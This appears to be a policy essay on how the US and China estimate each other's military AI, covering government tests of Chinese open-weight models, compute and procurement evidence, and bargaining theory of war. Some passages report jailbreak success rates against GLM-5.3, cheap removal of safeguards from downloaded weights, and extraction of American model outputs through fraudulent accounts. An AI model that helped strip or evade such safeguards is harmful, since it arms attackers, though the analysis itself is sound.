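American testers have the easier job because most Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China. The most detailed recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses abroad, and it released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, now has the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its test worked like this:

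1. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore could not see the questions or treat the testers differently from other users.
2. It used the developer's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two tests.
3. It gave the model nine tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics.
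4. It tested American models through cloud services, without the filters that normally surround them, so that refusals would not lower their scores.
5. It combined these results with older ones to estimate each model's overall ability.

Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into an attack | 21 | – | 38 | 41 | 57 |
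| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

The five models score about the same on the mathematics test but far apart on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that in cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The gap of four to seven months that UK AISI found is also for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

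Developers' own figures are more flattering than CAISI's. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had fixed before seeing any results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

Independent scores also depend on the tester's choices. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends. CAISI scored the model at 21% on ExploitBench in its 8 July report, and at 24% in a joint report with UK AISI two weeks later. A military that works with one model for a year may find better ways to use it than a testing centre does in three weeks.

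On 17 September, CAISI published its latest assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own analysis, done for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits without human help, five months after Mythos Preview had done so. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but an outside estimate of the lag is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI and put the lag at six to seven months.

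### How a gap of months can look like 3%

In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That sounds very different from CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap. Part of the difference may be real progress since April, but a gap in percentage points also depends on how hard the test is.

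CAISI's ability score shows why. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

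A government that looked only at easy tests would think the two sides were nearly level. If DeepSeek solves an easy task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a gap of about 3 points. If DeepSeek solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time, a gap of 51 points.

A single ability score can also mislead, because models are better at some tasks than others. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit, but in 41 tasks it never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. If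 so, Kimi K3's scores on ordinary tests don't reliably indicate its cyber skills.

None of CAISI's nine tests involves a military staff's work, such as reconciling two reports about the same ship, so analysts have to infer from the scores how well a model would do that work. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a summary and translation by the Chinese news site Huxiu of a Center for a New American Security report, states that leading Chinese models scored about 50 to 56% on tests such as SWE-Bench Pro. It adds that the models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though energy use and delays have prevented wide deployment. But SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, which is only loosely related to planning a military operation.

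### Testing American models

A Chinese tester cannot download Claude or GPT-5.5, so they have to send questions to servers that an American company controls. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that major Chinese developers have done this, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

The public versions have filters, however. The Decoder says the American models' full cyber abilities are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. A Chinese analyst who asks the public Claude to write an exploit is therefore mostly measuring the filter, and would underestimate American cyber strength if the military had a looser version like Claude Gov.

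The test may also reveal information about the tester, because an American company that noticed a long run of questions about one type of radar could guess what the tester was interested in. Chinese developers get no such information when CAISI runs their models on its own servers.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A rival cannot tell from public models how far ahead the best unreleased ones are. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. CAISI could test it, and in July reported that it scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 38% and 41% for the two public American models it compared. An analyst in Beijing with access only to those two would have put the American frontier much too low. Anthropic had announced that Mythos existed, but laboratories don't announce every model they build.

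Even invited evaluators can publish only part of what they see. In October 2026 the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, so a spy who stole all of it might still not know how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and proposes publishing more figures.

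OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to share one such figure, pretraining loss. In November OpenAI published its record going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

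As Kaplan points out, the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, though both have the same base model. A rival that knew only the pretraining loss would have missed the whole improvement. The scores are Z.ai's own, and the company admits that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

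China's models may also become harder to test. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and security and controllability. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing told laboratories to keep their best models closed, American testers would be in much the same position as Chinese ones.

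### What chips and data centres show

When outsiders can't test a model, they often try to infer its strength from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common method is to multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved and the training time. Suppose an analyst believes that a laboratory ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed for 90 days. The analyst would estimate 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the laboratory used only a quarter of the chips for this model and the rest for other work, the true figure would be 7.8 × 10^25, but the building would look the same from outside.

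Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show. His statement covers only one company, but overestimates like these could mislead both governments. A Chinese planner who believes that a model like Claude needs several times more compute than it does may wrongly conclude that China lacks the chips to build one. An American planner with the same belief may expect too much from export controls.

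Data centres are hard to hide because they need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimated in its *Geopolitics of AI* series in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, that figure would rise only to about 11%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that raw specifications can also overstate how well Chinese chips work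 in practice, because their software has more bugs and poorer documentation.

Procurement records can link chips to a buyer, which satellite images usually can't. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 procurement records on Nvidia chips. But even a delivery receipt would not show which model runs on the chips.

The larger difficulty is that military use of a finished model may take very little computing capacity. If 500 officers at a headquarters each asked a model 100 questions a day, and each question, with its documents and answer, took 5,000 tokens, they would use 250 million tokens a day. That is about 2,900 a second, which a few servers can handle. Fine-tuning can also take little computing capacity, as ChatBIT's developers showed. An army could therefore rely heavily on a model without building anything visible in satellite images.

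A very large data centre may have nothing to do with the armed forces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing capacity is not at the leading laboratories. A country's total capacity roughly limits how many large models it can train and run at once, but does not show how much of that capacity its armed forces use.

### Why the other layers leave so little to see

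Analysts can count missile silos because they are large and stay in one place. Radar can follow a test flight. A destroyer spends years in a shipyard, and a photograph shows roughly how many launch tubes it has. These observations limit how wrong an estimate of a weapon can be, though they don't reveal everything about it.

Fine-tuning a model only changes numbers in a file. The House committees, writing about American businesses, say that a model can move from one product to another under a new name, and that tracing it is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. An army has more to hide than those businesses do. Luong counts more than 100,000 public derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, but the PLA would have no reason to upload its own.

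Download counts don't measure military use either, because a whole army can work from a single download. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1. This is some evidence of the model's popularity, but a military could still be using it widely.

Integration leaves a few traces, because a headquarters needs antennas and cables to receive sensor data, and a rival may pick up some of the radio traffic. But the headquarters already had antennas before it adopted a language model, and an encrypted link carrying ship positions to the model looks much like one carrying them to an ordinary map display.

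How much a military relies on foundation models depends mostly on its users' habits, which are hard to measure from outside. A rival could watch exercises and time how long a fleet takes to react to an intruder, but a faster reaction might come from better radar, a new commander or rehearsal. The best evidence usually comes from spies, leaks or court cases such as Anthropic's.

Cyber operations are a partial exception because an attack can leave traces of the software used in it. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Knowing this doesn't identify the attacker, since people in any country can download both the tool and the model.

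### Civilian and military use of one model

An insurer and a navy can use the same model to track ships, the insurer to find late tankers and the navy to find tankers that might be carrying fuel for an enemy fleet. Both may ask it to compare a ship's reported position with a port record and flag any discrepancy. Even someone who could read that request might not be able to tell who had sent it, and an outsider who sees only encrypted traffic to a data centre knows much less.

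Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and fuel for most power stations needs much less enrichment than a bomb. A language model's parameters have no comparable threshold between civilian and military use, because a model that can summarise a hospital record can also summarise an intercepted message.

Even a model's hacking skill is ambiguous, because it can serve either defence or attack. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which could be patched or exploited. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack, but a high score doesn't show which use a government intends. Notices such as the PLA's request for a cyber training facility that works with DeepSeek are better evidence of intent than any test of the model.

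A government that counted only proven military uses of a rival's models would miss nearly all military uses. It could instead treat every capable civilian model as military, but that would count most of the rival's AI industry as part of the rival's armed forces.

### Two fleets with the same model

Suppose two fleets download the same open-weight model to track ships. The northern fleet has good data links and trained staff, and the southern fleet has neither.

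The northern fleet's data is ten minutes old when it reaches the model, and the southern fleet's is six hours old. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in ten minutes and 90 in six hours. The northern fleet therefore has to search about 20 square nautical miles to find the ship again, and the southern fleet about 25,000.

Each model also labels 200 ships a day, 20 of them wrongly. The northern staff have practised with the system and catch 16 of the errors, leaving 4. The southern staff catch 4, leaving 16. Some of those 16 could be fishing boats labelled as warships.

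A rival that tests the base model will get the same score for both fleets. It may also see similar servers and antennas. If it judges by these alone, it will overestimate the southern fleet and underestimate the northern one. Watching both for months might reveal that the northern fleet finds ships faster, but not whether the cause is its links or its staff. In a war, jamming the links would remove most of the advantage if they are the cause, but trained staff would notice that the data had gone stale and stop trusting it.

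### How quickly an estimate ages

The strongest open-weight model for cyber operations changed twice in about two months. CAISI's July report described GLM-5.2 as probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. Eight days after the date on the report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American cyber tests. By mid-September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in cyber skills.

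If an armed force replaces its model at random times, on average every four months, the chance that an assessment still describes the current model after *t* months is e^(−t/4). It falls to 47% after three months and 22% after six. The four-month average is an assumption, but an intelligence report that takes six months to write and approve could easily be out of date when it reaches a minister. New models are also harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

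Armed forces do not always install the newest model, so even an analyst who follows every release can misjudge which one a unit uses. A PLA unit on a closed network may keep a model for a year because it works well enough. An American analyst may overestimate such a unit by assuming it already has GLM-5.3, or underestimate it by relying on a 2025 notice that names DeepSeek.

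## How each side estimates the other

American government bodies regularly publish assessments of China's armed forces and its AI industry. Their published work on foundation models mostly covers Chinese companies' models and chips, because these are much easier to study than the PLA's use of them.

### What US government bodies conclude

The Department of Defense released its annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), just before Christmas 2025. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), officials wrote that China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" had made progress on language models in 2024, narrowing the gap with the leading American ones. This assessment covers commercial labs and universities in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and does not address how widely the PLA uses these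 models.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, published its annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and concluded that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Neither finding shows how close China is to the United States, because the first only ranks it among competitors and the second describes a goal. The agencies also warned that AI had already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, but China was not fighting in those conflicts.

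The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production, from chips to model weights. The commission found that the PLA wants advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons and that China is trying to evade American export controls to get them, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story. The commission judged that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail those from Nvidia and AMD, and called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, 2026). It also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries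 such as Malaysia.

Procurement records support the claim about demand. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. But nuclear simulations can use these chips without a language model. Running a finished model can also take very few chips, so a shortage would hold back the training of new Chinese models much more than the PLA's use of existing ones.

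The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China make the boldest public claim about Chinese models. In the foreword to their committees' November report, they write that it is no longer safe to assume these models are six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence is that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, a model five months older, at building cyber exploits. That five-month gap does little to refute the six-month estimate. Their point about access is stronger. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but anyone, including a PLA unit, can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

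The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents found such copying from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in military research too. But an American official who attributed all of China's progress to copying would expect that progress to stop when the copying stopped, and could badly underestimate China's own laboratories.

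### Is the PLA ahead, level or behind?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China about AI because it was in the lead. The Cipher Brief argues, plausibly, that a lead of a few months in models is militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It also claims that the real gap is China's ability to put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. But if armed forces need years to absorb AI, the PLA would need years too. The Pentagon also didn't wait for a new law before it replaced Claude in Maven with ChatGPT and Grok.

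Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, made a more careful version of this argument to The Cipher Brief. Once models are good enough, he said, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to use them in real work. A three-month lead could then disappear quickly. Estes offered no evidence that the PLA is better at any of this. He thinks the Pentagon's main obstacle is getting from a prototype to a system that people trust, and CSET's study of procurement requests suggests that much of the PLA's work is also at the prototype stage.

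Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, another security company, declined to rank the two countries. He pointed out that China has unreleased models, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". His caution is reasonable, since American laboratories also have unreleased models.

Some of the evidence in this debate is about civilian use of AI. An article in The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. The article concedes that the figures describe the civilian economy but suggests that the Pentagon has a similar problem. The figures are weak evidence for that, because a country's civilian adoption rate does not show how much its armed forces use AI.

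On public evidence, China is some months behind the United States in base models and much further behind in chips. There isn't enough evidence to tell which country's armed forces have better adapted and integrated their models, or whose officers rely on them more sensibly. CSET's researchers seem to agree that this is an open question. Probasco and colleagues recommend sustained monitoring of Chinese sources for early signs that the PLA has put its AI into operation.

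### How Chinese scholars and officials describe American military AI

The PLA has long learned from American wars. The speed of the American victory over Iraq in 1991 helped persuade China's leaders to modernise their forces, and Chinese officers have very probably studied Caracas and Iran just as closely. But foreigners have lost access to several of the publications where such lessons used to appear.

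Civilian scholars are easier to read. Qi Haotian teaches international studies at Peking University and writes for China-US Focus, an English-language website aimed at foreigners. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that the United States is speeding up its use of military AI to preserve its advantage on future battlefields. Qi believes both countries already use AI widely in their weapons and support systems, and are exploring its use to combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders make decisions. In Qi's account, each side spends more partly because it feels pressure to catch up with the other's new deployments, and partly because it hopes new technology will change the balance in its favour.

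Qi's essay is more useful as evidence of how a Chinese scholar understands American motives than as an estimate of American strength. It does not name Maven or any language model, give performance figures, or separate foundation models from older AI. Qi cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as evidence of American restraint. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers weapon systems, and software that ranks targets for a human planner can greatly influence a strike without being an autonomous weapon.

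In the official statements that Qi describes, Beijing calls on major powers to develop military AI with "prudence and responsibility", keep it under human control and avoid an arms race. The statements contain no estimate of what American systems can do.

Qi wrote more than three months after the strikes on Iran began, but mentions neither Iran nor Venezuela. A Chinese staff officer could draw two opposite lessons from the public reports on those operations, and might well believe both. One is that the PLA would have to move and hide its forces much faster, since the reports describe hundreds of suggested targets and planning that took seconds instead of days. The other is that American planners trust their databases too much and that an enemy could exploit this, since old data apparently led to the missile strike on the school in Minab.

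The operations against Venezuela and Iran are not good guides to a war with China, because neither country could attack American satellites, networks and data centres on the scale that China could. A system that worked well over Caracas might fail in the Taiwan Strait because its data stopped arriving, even if its language model was excellent.

### Weaknesses that Chinese authors see in the PLA

Chinese experts are often less impressed by the PLA than American officials are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. China's leaders expect AI to be central to future wars, but the experts who wrote these articles described technical obstacles that could keep the PLA from benefiting. They worried about collecting and managing military data, networks that an enemy could attack, and testing.

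The review predates DeepSeek's R1, so any complaints in it about the quality of Chinese language models are out of date. But a better base model does not solve the problems with data, networks and testing. For example, downloading GLM-5.3 would not correct a unit's ten years of badly labelled sonar recordings.

Such self-criticism can be self-serving, though. An engineer who wants money for better sensors has a reason to call the existing ones bad, and the Pentagon official who complained that GenAI.mil could not read an inbox may have wanted a bigger software budget.

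People inside an organisation also hear about failures that outsiders never see. Suppose each army tries ten AI systems and four work. An American officer hears about all ten American trials but only the four Chinese successes, which suppliers advertise, and the reverse is true for a Chinese officer. Each may conclude that their own side is behind, although the two armies have done equally well.

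### The evidence available to each side

Analysts studying China's military use of foundation models can find many procurement requests but few results from them. Those studying American use have user numbers, leaks and combat reports, but almost no technical detail.

| Question | Public evidence about China | Public evidence about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What does the military want? | Thousands of procurement requests, some of them detailed | Published strategies and broad contracts |
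| How many people use the models? | No count | About 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil |
| Has the military used them in combat? | No known case | Press reports, partly supported by officials and a court |
| Do the systems work? | Suppliers' claims and researchers' complaints | Officials' praise. The Pentagon's test results are secret |

Part of the difference comes from combat experience rather than secrecy. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody could leak a report of a Chinese language model choosing targets in one. Even the PLA's own commanders do not know how their systems would perform in a war, while American commanders have some idea, at least against weaker enemies.

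An analyst who relies on procurement requests counts many systems that later fail, because the requests come from the start of a project. Combat reports cover only systems that the military trusted enough to use, so they don't show how many others it abandoned.

### Taking a request for a capability

*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, mistakes a request for evidence of use. It begins with the claim that the PLA "is actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for sophisticated cyber training, but its evidence is that the PLA had sought servers able to run these models for a command system, not for a cyber exercise. The article is a rewritten agency story, and editors can lose details such as the word "sought" each time they rewrite a story.

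An analyst who counts procurement requests could overestimate how many systems the PLA uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of requests lead to a contract, half of the contracts produce a working system, and units still use half of those systems a year later. Of 100 requests, only 15 (100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) would end in a system still in use, so counting all 100 would give almost seven times the true number. The analyst could also miss systems that never appeared in a notice, since a unit can download an open-weight model for free.

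Chinese analysts can make the same mistake with American announcements. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which is meant to produce AI that works when an enemy has cut or jammed communications. According to The Cipher Brief, the project is still at an early stage. The announcement is therefore not evidence that American units can already keep using their models after losing contact with a data centre. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 declared that speed wins, but in The Cipher Brief's view the budget did not reflect that priority.

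### Taking a company's claim for a deployment

The claim that a PLA theatre command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport apparently comes from DataExa itself. It may be true, but the command might only have watched a demonstration or tried the software in one exercise, and a salesperson could describe either as use.

A Chinese analyst would be guessing in the same way if they took Primer Technologies' advertising as proof that American forces choose targets from Primer's automated reports.

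A later contract to maintain or expand a system would be better evidence, because few units pay to maintain software they never installed. So would a request to train more operators or a complaint from an officer who has to use the system. Analysts can also state how far their evidence goes. Haver, writing for Recorded Future (2025), marked the PLA's purchases as "likely" but not its designs. A newspaper that shortens both to "uses" removes that distinction.

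### Assuming that the rival thinks as one does

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the first missiles had already arrived. The analysts reached that conclusion partly because the risk seemed too great, and they assumed Soviet leaders would weigh it much as they did.

Analysts could make a similar error about decision-support systems. American officials describe Maven as a way for planners to work faster while humans select the targets. Probasco and colleagues attribute the PLA's interest in such systems partly to its low opinion of its officers' judgment, which an American analyst could overlook by assuming that the PLA wants only faster planning. A commander who distrusts the staff may want them to follow the software more closely than an American commander would, even if the two armies had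 almost identical software.

A Chinese analyst used to the close government oversight of Alibaba and Tencent could misjudge American companies. The American military reportedly used Claude against Iran within hours of President Trump banning it, whereas such an analyst might have expected it to disappear from military networks that day.

Some analysts make the opposite mistake and hold the rival to a standard that they don't apply to their own country. In September 2024, He Lei, a retired Chinese general and former deputy director of the Academy of Military Sciences, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* says this would suggest an interest in reducing the risks, but argues that "the opposite is true" because China is using AI to strengthen its military. A state can want to reduce the risks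 of military AI while still developing it. The United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and went on building Maven. The PLA's research therefore doesn't prove that He Lei was insincere, though he may have been.

### Preparing for the worst case

Military planners often have good reason to plan for a stronger enemy than they expect. Suppose analysts believe that a rival's AI assistant cuts the time it needs to find a ship by between 0 and 60 minutes, with every value equally likely. Their average estimate is 30 minutes. A navy wastes money if it prepares for too large a reduction and loses ships if it prepares for too small a one. If each minute of underestimation does nine times as much harm as each minute of overestimation, the navy minimizes its expected harm by preparing for a reduction of 54 minutes.

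Let *x* be the reduction that the navy prepares for, and *F*(*x*) the chance that the true reduction is smaller. Raising *x* by a minute adds 1 to the loss with probability *F*(*x*) and subtracts 9 with probability 1 − *F*(*x*). The navy should raise *x* until the expected increase equals the expected decrease, when *F*(*x*) = 9(1 − *F*(*x*)), or *F*(*x*) = 0.9. It should therefore prepare for a reduction of 54 minutes.

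If better intelligence narrowed the range to 20–40 minutes, the average would still be 30, but the navy would need to prepare for only 38 minutes. So the rival's secrecy alone adds 16 minutes to the plan.

This becomes a mistake when someone treats the planning figure as the estimate. A minister who hears that "we must be ready for 54 minutes" may remember that the assistant saves 54 minutes, and the next planners may add their own margin to that figure.

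Analysts exaggerate a rival's ability even more when they assume the worst about several things at once. An analyst might assume that the PLA's base model, adaptation, integration and officers are each in the top tenth of what seems possible. If the four layers were independent, the chance of all four being that good would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They are probably correlated, because a well-run force tends to do several things well, but all four together would still be much less likely than any one alone.

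### Incentives to exaggerate

Many of those who publish estimates benefit from a particular answer. The chairmen of the House committees want to restrict Chinese models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concludes that the PLA is trying hard to get around export controls and that the controls have kept China behind. Both conclusions may be true, but each is also an argument for keeping the controls. Security companies such as Recorded Future, Binary Defense and TrustedSec sell protection against the threats their staff describe.

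Others gain by making the problem look smaller. Bessent was explaining why talks with Beijing were worthwhile, and saying that America was ahead helped his case. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and has said that export controls effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centres. According to Stan, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips there in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them. A Reuters review cited by AsiaOne found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that used Nvidia's restricted chips.

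In China, suppliers such as DataExa exaggerate the PLA's capabilities, and researchers seeking funding have a reason to exaggerate American capabilities. Diplomats who present China as the restrained power would rather not publicize the PLA's experiments with AI for attack. An American analyst who reads only suppliers' claims would therefore get a very different picture of the PLA from one who reads only diplomatic statements.

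### Public and secret assessments

Public assessments may differ from secret ones. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so they know things about China's use of AI that they have not published. The annex might contain proof that a PLA headquarters relies on DeepSeek, or evidence that most of its trials have failed. China's secret estimates of the American military are even harder to guess, because little of the PLA's public analysis reaches foreigners.

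A government can also sound surer in public than in private. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public paper based on it. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the secret estimate's caveats. The secret estimate was also badly wrong, so access to classified information does not guarantee a correct answer.

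## How doubt about a rival's strength can lead to war or an arms race

A government can misjudge its rival for years without a war. War kills people and is expensive, so two governments in a dispute would both do better if they agreed at the start to roughly the settlement a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such an agreement. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and will to fight that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. The second is that one side is about to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength.

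### When no bargain satisfies both sides

Suppose states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of sea, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A believes it would win with probability p_A. Its losses from fighting, win or lose, would be c_A, measured as a share of what the whole sea is worth to A. A therefore expects to get p_A − c_A from war and prefers any larger share to fighting. B estimates its own probability of winning as p_B and, with losses of c_B, prefers any share above p_B − c_B.

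Both minimum shares have to fit into 1. No bargain satisfies both sides when

p_A + p_B − 1 > c_A + c_B

A's and B's true chances of winning add up to 1, so the left side measures how much the two estimates together overstate those chances. The right side is the combined cost of the war. If the two states agree on the odds, the left side is zero and some bargain always exists.

Suppose two states, A and B, each put their own chance of winning a war at 0.6 and their own cost of fighting at 0.08 of the value of what they are disputing. Each then insists on at least 0.52 of it, and no division satisfies both because their demands add up to 1.04. If better information lowered A's estimate to 0.55 and B's to 0.5, A would accept 0.47 and B would accept 0.42, leaving 0.11 to bargain over. At least one estimate would still be wrong, since the two add up to 1.05, but a bargain exists as long as that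 excess of 0.05 is smaller than the two states' combined cost of fighting, which is 0.16.

States can also go to war when they agree on the odds of winning, because one may not know how much the other minds the cost. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 50%. War would cost A 0.08 of the value of what is in dispute, and A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight over. If A demands half, B always accepts. But A does better on average by demanding 0.66, even though this creates a 40% chance that B fights.

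Military AI could also hide how willing a government is to fight. Some of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI may make going to war less politically damaging. A rival can't see how many casualties a government expects its drones and planning software to prevent.

### Why governments do not simply tell each other

Both states would gain from sharing what they know, since that would show them which bargains are possible. But each also wants the larger share, so each has a reason to say whatever would make the other demand less, whether or not it is true. Neither can therefore learn anything from the other's words alone. For example, in July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

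Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5, so both countries could have preferred a bargain to war only if their combined losses from fighting equaled at least about half the value of what was at stake. Japan had better spies, and it knew much more than Russia did about how its own army had improved over the previous decade. It could not convince Russia of this improvement, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proof would have meant explaining the plan of attack, making it less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions and lost the war.

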